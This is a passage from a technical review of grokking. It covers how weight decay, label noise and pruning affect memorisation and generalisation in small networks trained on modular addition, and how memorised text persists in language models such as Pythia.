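After memorisation, test loss dropped sharply and test accuracy approached 100% while the weight norm was still growing. The norm began to fall only at about step 10,000, and test accuracy then rose slowly the rest of the way. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the squared weights fell from the end of memorisation. One likely reason for the difference is that weight decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step in their run and only 0.02% in this one.

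He and colleagues explain the middle stage as a balance between the loss gradient, which enlarges the weights, and weight decay, which prunes the frequencies that have lost the competition within each neuron. Steps 2,200 to 10,000 allow enough time for this pruning, since decay alone would shrink an unopposed component to about a fifth of its size. Their evidence for pruning includes a rise in the neurons' average inverse participation ratio.

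That ratio can rise without any pruning. Suppose a neuron's strongest frequency has a strength of 1 and the ten others available for P = 23 have 0.3 each. The ratio is then 0.30. If the strongest frequency triples and the others don't change, the ratio rises to 0.83. Because the norm was growing, this kind of growth could explain much of the measured rise. The middle stage would then fit the third view at least as well as the first. In either case, the run shows that a network can make most of the jump while its total norm increases, even with strong weight decay.

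### Rebuilding the rule from a memorising network

Another way to look for a hidden rule is to reduce a memorising network to its strongest waves and test whether the result can add. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) did this with networks of 256 ReLU neurons. They were trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97, using AdamW with a decay setting of 1. Some networks had wrong labels on up to 30% of their training examples.

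In most neurons of the networks that had generalised, the input weights were close to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value. Within each of these neurons, the two sets of input weights and the output weights had the same frequency. The output phase equalled the sum of the two input phases, which makes the neuron respond to a + b.

Swaroop then replaced the weights of every neuron with ideal waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs. The trained network supplied only the frequency and the three phases. These are the average accuracies on unseen pairs over 15 random starts:

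| Network | As trained | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, on reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 30% wrong labels, on reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The 85.2% figure is the most relevant to what happens before a jump in test accuracy, because it comes from networks that had just memorised correct labels. The contrast between 0.40% and 95.8% is more striking, but it comes from networks that had finished training and never generalised.

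Much of that accuracy comes from the reconstruction, which keeps only one frequency in each neuron, gives all neurons the same strength and sets their biases to zero. Swaroop also built networks of the same width from scratch, giving each neuron random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum, and these reached 98.5%. The trained network therefore needs to supply little more than the relation between the phases. An accuracy of 85% is roughly what we would expect if three quarters of the neurons obeyed this relation and the rest added noise.

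Memorising could also produce this relation. Every correctly labelled training example satisfies a + b = c, so a neuron that helps to fit many of them tends to acquire matching phases, whether or not the network uses those phases to answer new questions. But the reconstruction cannot produce a rule on its own, since applying it to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1%, the same as guessing.

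A network may have a rule even if its reconstruction fails. Networks with tanh neurons, which turn any input into a value between −1 and 1, reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, but their reconstructions scored 0.8% because the networks' phases obey a slightly different relation.

Swaroop also ran a version that keeps the learned wave sizes and biases. It mainly removes each neuron's weaker frequencies, so it comes close to deleting the memorising components by hand. On networks that had just memorised, its accuracy was between 37% and 63% across levels of label noise, compared with about 67% to 86% for the idealised version. The large gain over the trained networks suggests that part of the rule was present but hidden. The remaining errors suggest that the network still had to adjust its wave sizes and biases.

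The trained networks' test accuracy also supports the idea that memorisation hides the rule. Guessing would give about 1% modulo 97, but the networks that had just memorised correct labels got 0.00%. In the run by He and colleagues, test accuracy likewise fell from 5% to zero early in training. This is probably because, if (a, b) is not in the training set, no training example whose first number is a has the answer a + b. A network that links each number to the answers it has seen with it will then give the right answer a lower score. The network can answer such a pair correctly only once this effect shrinks or the rule outweighs it.

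### Improving features and a biased last layer

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network into two parts. The layers before the last turn an input into features, and the last layer, the readout, turns those features into logits. They trained transformers and attention-free networks on modular addition, sparse parity and combining permutations, and tracked the features and the readout separately.

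The quality of the features can be measured by grouping inputs by correct answer, projecting their features onto randomly chosen directions, and checking whether a flat boundary still separates the groups. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of directions at which it does so in half of the trials, so a lower number means better separated groups. The critical dimension fell throughout training, and between about 20% and 80% of its total fall on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise. This suggests that the features were already improving before the rise.

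For unseen examples, only about 5% to 50% of the improvement in the features came before test accuracy rose, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that was already complete by then. However, removing memorising components from the earlier layers could also separate the groups better, so this result does not prove that the network was still building the rule.

Chou and colleagues argue that the readout adapts too closely to the training examples. As evidence, they measured how well similarities between features match the right answers. The match was better for training examples than for unseen ones. This difference was largest around the time the network finished memorising, and it disappeared as the network generalised. It was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok.

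They interpret the measure as the direction in which training pushes the readout. But its formula contains only the features and the labels, not the readout's weights, so the difference is equally good evidence that the earlier layers process training examples differently from unseen ones. In that case, memorisation is not confined to the readout, and replacing the readout would not be enough to reveal a finished rule.

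Chou and colleagues test that possibility more directly by freezing the features and training a new readout on the same training examples, with strong weight decay. If the new readout answers unseen examples much better than the old one, the features already supported better generalisation than the old readout achieved. When they applied this test to the handwritten-digit example from *Omnigrok*, the new readout's accuracy was falling before the network generalised, so the features were getting worse. With normal starting weights and the full training set, the delay in generalisation disappeared. The delay in that example may therefore include recovery from damage early in training, and the example is a poor guide to cleanup in modular addition.

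### Intervening on decay and on the weights

Measurements from ordinary training can't fully separate removing memorisation from building the general rule, because weight decay and the loss gradient act together. Changing the decay doesn't fully separate them either. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, networks with a frozen norm or frozen decay did not generalise, but both changes can slow building as well as removal. On the third view, switching decay off at the start of cleanup would also take away the leftover error that improves the features. Switching off the loss gradient instead would not help, since decay alone favours neither the rule nor the memorising part.

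A two-layer network without attention would allow a cleaner experiment, because each neuron's weights split into frequencies. Starting from a network that has just memorised, one could continue training in two ways:

| What stays fixed | What training can change | If memorisation hides a finished rule | If the rule is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's strongest frequency | All other frequencies | Test accuracy jumps | Test accuracy stays low |
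| All other frequencies | Each neuron's strongest frequency | Test accuracy stays low | Test accuracy can jump |

If test accuracy jumped in both cases, either process alone would be enough. If it jumped in neither, the network would need both processes. The first case requires checking that the other frequencies shrink, because they could form a new rule of their own.

One could also delete each neuron's weaker frequencies at regular intervals during training and test the reduced network on unseen pairs without further training. Unlike restricted loss, this would not mix in logits from the training pairs. As a comparison, one could keep a random frequency in each neuron instead. If the reduced network reached nearly 100% test accuracy long before the full network improved, removing memorisation would be the main cause of the jump. If both improved together, the network would still have been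 building the rule during the jump.

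## When memorisation survives weight decay

A network can reach high test accuracy and still retain some of what it memorised. Weight decay removes a memorised answer most easily when the rest of the network gives the same answer with smaller weights. That can't happen for a wrongly labelled example, because the rule the network has learned gives a different answer, or for an isolated fact, because it follows from no rule. The network can fit such examples only by memorising them, so the loss gradient keeps restoring the weights that store them.

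Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the labelled answer's logit is much larger when the label contradicts the rule. Suppose the task is addition modulo 113, and the rule gives its answer a logit 10 higher than that of every other answer. If the training label agrees with the rule, the gradient on that answer's logit is about 0.005 in size. If the label is wrong, the network gives the labelled answer a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient on its logit is almost 1 in size, about 200 times as large.

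One can estimate how much decay a memory withstands. Suppose that storing one example takes a squared norm of κ per unit of logit, as in the two-factor case, and that the loss is an average over n examples. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², storing the example lowers the sum of loss and penalty only if

$$\frac{\lambda\kappa}{2}<\frac{g}{n}$$

where g is the size of the gradient before the network has stored anything. For a label that the rule already gives, g is 0.005, so fairly weak decay removes the memory. For a wrong label, g is almost 1, and decay has to be about 200 times stronger. Between these two strengths, decay removes redundant memories but keeps the wrong labels. (This assumes plain gradient descent, so it is only a rough guide to AdamW.)

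### Learning the rule from wrong labels

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. Their main network had 500 neurons that square their input, and they trained it for 2,000 steps with squared loss and AdamW. The training set was half of the pairs modulo 97, with random labels on 35% of them, or about 1,650 examples. The result depended on the decay setting:

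| Decay setting | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorised |
| 5 | 70–90% | Near 100% | Partly memorised |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Not memorised |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | Lost, along with the rule |

With weight decay set to 15, the network output the true sum even for wrongly labelled training pairs, which is why its training accuracy was low. At 20, it learned the rule and then lost it, because the decay was too strong for the network to keep any fit to the data.

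Decay can therefore erase wrong labels, but in this experiment it had to be very strong. With a learning rate of 0.01 and PyTorch's version of the rule, a weight decay of 15 removes 15% of each weight per step, 150 times as much as in Nanda and colleagues' run. Given plenty of training data, the network with 500 neurons corrected some wrong labels even without decay, but a network with 5,000 neurons did not, which Doshi and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity to memorise.

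The network trained without decay had memorised more than a thousand wrong answers and still answered almost every unseen pair correctly, so memorisation doesn't have to stop a network from applying the rule. In the runs with decay, test accuracy jumped first, while training accuracy was still high. Training accuracy fell suddenly later, as the network lost the wrong labels. The memorising part may have shrunk somewhat before that, but the network clearly did not have to erase it to generalise.

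### Pruning the memorising neurons

Doshi and colleagues calculated each neuron's inverse participation ratio, averaged over its two sets of input weights and its output weights, to find out which neurons memorised. In the network trained without weight decay, the neurons formed two groups, one with weights concentrated in frequency and one with weights spread across frequencies. They then removed neurons one at a time.

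Removing the least concentrated neurons first steadily lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on unseen pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When the most concentrated neurons were removed first, test accuracy fell and the network still produced the wrong labels it had memorised. These results are much more direct evidence than the Gini coefficients provide that memorising weights are spread over many frequencies. They also show that one network can hold the two solutions in largely separate neurons, which is an assumption of the first view.

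With little or no decay, removing the unconcentrated neurons can increase test loss even if accuracy doesn't change, because these neurons help to cancel unwanted terms. Squaring neurons produce the wave in a + b − c as well as these unwanted terms, which cancel fully only in a very wide network. Each memorising neuron must help to store several examples, because a look-up table with two neurons per example would need about 3,300 neurons for the wrong labels alone.

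Pruning can also reveal memories that no longer affect the network's answers. At a decay setting of 5, removing the concentrated neurons increased accuracy on the wrong labels. Some memories that seemed to have gone were therefore still there, but the rule was outweighing them. At a setting of 15, the same procedure recovered very little, so the stronger decay had removed nearly all the memorisation. The logits that Doshi and colleagues plotted for wrongly labelled examples still had a small second peak at the memorised answer.

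Dropout had a similar effect to weight decay in this network and left mostly concentrated neurons. Doshi and colleagues suggest that several neurons can share a frequency, so the network keeps the rule when dropout switches some of them off, but loses memorised answers. They describe both methods as converting memorising neurons into generalising ones. However, they compared separately trained networks, which doesn't show that any individual neuron changed from memorising to generalising.

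Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's output using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, then multiplies the result by a trainable factor. In networks trained this way on 65% of the pairs, with 20% of the labels randomised, the spread-out neurons remained, but training gave them smaller factors than it gave the concentrated ones. A network can therefore stop giving memorised answers while keeping the neurons that store them.

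In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, only weight decay made the network ignore all the wrong labels. Under cross-entropy, this worked only within a narrow range of settings, and with stronger decay the network learned neither the labels nor the rule. This fits the calculation above, in which a wrong label keeps producing a gradient close to 1 however strongly the network favours the rule's answer. Decay strong enough to overcome that gradient may also be nearly strong enough to destroy the rule.

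### Losing the rule after learning it

Longer training does not always clean up a network. In Prakash and Martin's digit experiment without weight decay, test accuracy had fallen from its peak to about 50% by ten million steps, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. (They describe this as a return to chance, but guessing among ten digits would give 10%.)

With a decay setting of 0.01, test accuracy dropped only slightly and then stayed near its peak. At the learning rate of 0.0005, this setting halves a weight in about 139,000 steps if no gradient opposes the decay, so even such weak decay can shrink weights substantially over ten million steps. Without decay, a network that already fits its examples can drift away from a good solution.

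Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and compared the result with a matrix of random numbers. Shuffling destroys any pattern among the weights, so any remaining differences come from individual weights of unusual size. They counted the outliers, which they call correlation traps, in the shuffled matrix's spectrum. They found none before the collapse. At the end of training, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average without weight decay and 2 with it. The strongest pattern in that layer had also changed from a smooth ring into a shape like the digit 8.

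Prakash and Martin conclude that the network had begun to memorise particular training images. If so, this memorisation appeared after the network had generalised, rather than surviving from the start of training. The timing supports their conclusion, but the outliers alone don't explain how far accuracy falls, since the second layer had one outlier both with and without weight decay.

They also report a collapse in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The key frequencies were 6, 16 and 49 throughout:

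| Measure | Before generalising | After generalising | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of the embedding's squared norm at the key frequencies | 28% | 89% | 12% |
| Power of the strongest key frequency in the logits, relative to its value after generalising | 0.4 | 1 | 48 |

The embedding was no longer concentrated, as if cleanup had been reversed. Prakash and Martin call this catastrophic forgetting. But the waves that carry out the addition were stronger than ever in the logits, which suggests that the network still had the rule and something else was outweighing it. Stored training answers can't explain most of the growth at the strongest frequency, because a look-up table would strengthen all 56 frequencies about equally, and the strongest key frequency had eight times the power of the weakest.

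The training data stayed the same, unlike in ungrokking. Prakash and Martin do not give the decay setting for this run, so we can't tell from it whether a network can collapse despite decay. The digit experiment shows only that long training without decay can undo generalisation.

### From addition tables to language models

Large language models learn under very different conditions. In Nanda and colleagues' run, every training example contributed to the gradient at every step. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, often passes over its text only once, so the loss can restore a memorised passage only when that passage or a similar one appears again.

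Decay is also slower in language models. At the common weight decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, an unopposed weight takes about 23,000 steps to halve, compared with 693 in Nanda and colleagues' run. Language models also contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal values to a standard size. If one of these directly follows a weight matrix, shrinking the matrix doesn't change the output, so decay cannot weaken what the matrix stores. Finally, much of what a language model memorises is unrelated facts, which no general rule can replace.

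Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured how decay acts on memorised text in Pythia, a family of language models with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or parts of words), reproduced the next 32 exactly. At each checkpoint they simulated one training step and divided the change in loss on a passage x into contributions from different sources. The contribution of weight decay is approximately

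$$\Delta \ell_{\text{decay}}(x)\approx-\alpha\lambda\,\langle\theta,\nabla\ell(x)\rangle$$

The same product of weights and gradient appears in the balance equation for decay and loss, so decay increases the loss on a passage whenever making all the weights slightly larger would reduce that loss.

For memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, both decay and training on other text tended to increase the loss, especially in the lowest layers. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model needs the repetitions to restore these memories. The increase was much smaller for memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, and in the 1-billion-weight model the effect of decay on them approached zero in the second half of training.

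Decay also opposed the memorised passages less as model size increased, and in the largest models, of up to 6.9 billion weights, it slightly favoured them on average. This does not fit well with the idea that decay generally removes memorisation. However, Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished model could still reproduce, so their sample leaves out memories that decay had already erased. They also had to estimate part of AdamW's internal state. They measured the direction in which decay pushes at a given moment, but did not train models with different decay settings to test how much a model would remember without it.

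The order of learning also differs from that in grokking. By step 10,000, the 1-billion-weight model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would eventually memorise. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Memorisation and this kind of generalisation developed together, without the long period in grokking when a model can only memorise.

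Setting a very small, selected share of the weights to zero stopped the models from reciting the passages, as removing selected weights removed memorised answers in Doshi and colleagues' networks. Loss on the comparison text changed little. In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation. That head is more likely to be part of a shared recall mechanism than the place where the model stores every passage.

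In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied decay during pretraining in models with up to 4 billion weights. They report that stronger decay reduced overfitting to the training data. This is direct evidence that decay affects how closely a language model fits its training text, but overfitting is measured as an average over many passages, so it doesn't show which memories disappear. They also cite a finding from Bordt and colleagues (2025) that is more relevant to individual memories, which is that decay makes models forget more of the benchmark questions that had leaked into their training data.

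Han and colleagues found a pattern that resembles the timing of grokking but can be explained without any removal of memorisation. For a 1-billion-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight, a decay setting of 0.6 gave the lowest loss on unseen text. With seven times as much training, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. The best setting was thus roughly inversely proportional to the length of training, much as the delay in grokking is inversely proportional to decay. Han and colleagues cite Wang and Aitchison (2024), who showed that AdamW's weights behave like a running average of past updates. Weaker decay makes the average reach further back, and a longer run may simply benefit from a longer average.
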